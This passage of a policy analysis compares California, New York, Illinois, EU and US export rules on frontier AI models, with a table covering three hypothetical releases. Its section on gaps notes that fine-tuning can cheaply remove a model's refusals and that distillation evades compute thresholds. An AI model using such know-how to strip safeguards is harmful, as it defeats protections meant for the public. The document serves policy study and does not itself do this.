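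California's definition of catastrophic risk contains a version of the marginal-risk argument. It excludes information that a model provides if the public can already get it in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could point to a library book but not to a rival's chatbot, so companies can't justify a dangerous answer by showing that the last model released also gave it.

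California makes no exception for academic research (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) exempts only accredited colleges and universities in New York state, when they do academic research on AI models, so Stanford would not qualify. For now this hardly matters, because no university is likely to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

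A university could more easily fine-tune someone else's frontier model. The result would still be a frontier model, since both laws also count the computation used in the original training. But the university probably would not become a frontier developer, because the laws define one by the computation that the person "has used, or intends to use". The wording leaves some doubt, which a clear rule for fine-tuning like the EU's would remove.

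New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers can already register. The act's fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply only to large developers.

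Illinois has gone further with a law, signed on 6 July, that requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Congress could still replace these state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also give AI companies a duty of care, a general legal obligation to avoid causing harm. The power to block models could stop a dangerous set of weights before anyone downloaded it, which no disclosure rule can do.

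### Export rules and weights

The US Export Administration Regulations generally do not cover published software and technology, meaning anything that people can freely obtain and pass on. A developer can therefore usually put model weights on a public website without an export licence. If the developer sends the weights only to approved researchers who are not allowed to share them, the weights do not count as published, and controls can apply, for instance on transfers to foreign armies.

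In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the first US export control specifically for model weights. It would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

Export controls, like the EU's open-source exemption, can create more legal work for a more cautious release. A company may need a licence to send a strong model to one foreign laboratory but not to publish it worldwide. This has some logic, because export controls can't contain a file that is already public, but it doesn't discourage developers from publishing the file.

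### Three releases compared

The table applies the rules to three hypothetical releases in December 2026. It includes the RAISE Act, although New York cannot enforce it until January 2027.

| Release | EU AI Act | California and New York | US export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university's small fine-tuned model, free to download and share | Probably no duties as a model provider | No duties | Generally none |
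| A company's public research weights, trained with 10²⁴ operations, under a research-only licence | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary; a representative if the company is outside the EU | No duties | Usually none if anyone may pass the weights on |
| A large company's model, trained with over 10²⁶ operations, hosted for selected testers | Notice to the Commission if the company plans to market the model; other duties depend on whether access counts as marketing | Safety framework, summaries of internal risks and incident reports; no deployment report if the testers mainly evaluate the model | Testers do not receive the weights |

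Release to selected testers is the hardest case under EU law. The act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, but the Commission expects developers to notify it during training and to manage systemic risks from the start of the main training run. These expectations fit a company that plans to sell its model, but it is less clear how they apply to one that trains a powerful model for research and never intends to release it.

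### What the laws miss

The thresholds are based on the computation used to train a model, which is a poor guide to the harm a small change can do. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. Removing a strong model's refusals also usually takes far less than a third of the original training computation. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently reach its threshold. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that a much smaller change had significantly altered a model's systemic risk, but its guidelines give no example of this.

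Distillation is also hard to regulate with compute thresholds, because a developer does not have to count the computation used to train the teacher model. Epoch AI estimates that 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Training a student model with 32 billion weights on that many tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a fortieth of the Commission's lowest fallback threshold for modifications.

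Specialised models can fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The guidelines give the example of a model that only turns text into speech, which is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10²⁴ operations. VibeVoice, whose code Microsoft withdrew because of misuse, would probably fall into this category. The duties to document the model and report serious incidents do not apply to such a voice generator, but other parts of the act still can, including the duty to mark artificial audio.

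A leak like LLaMA's might also go unreported. In California and New York, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Developers must report such an incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but by then the weights may have been public for months. The EU's approach is better because the Commission treats the theft of a systemic-risk model's weights as a serious incident in itself. The Commission can also order a developer to recall a model, though a recall would not remove private copies.

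The revenue test leaves another gap, because a start-up with few customers but wealthy investors could train a frontier model and publish its weights without releasing any assessment of catastrophic risk. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.
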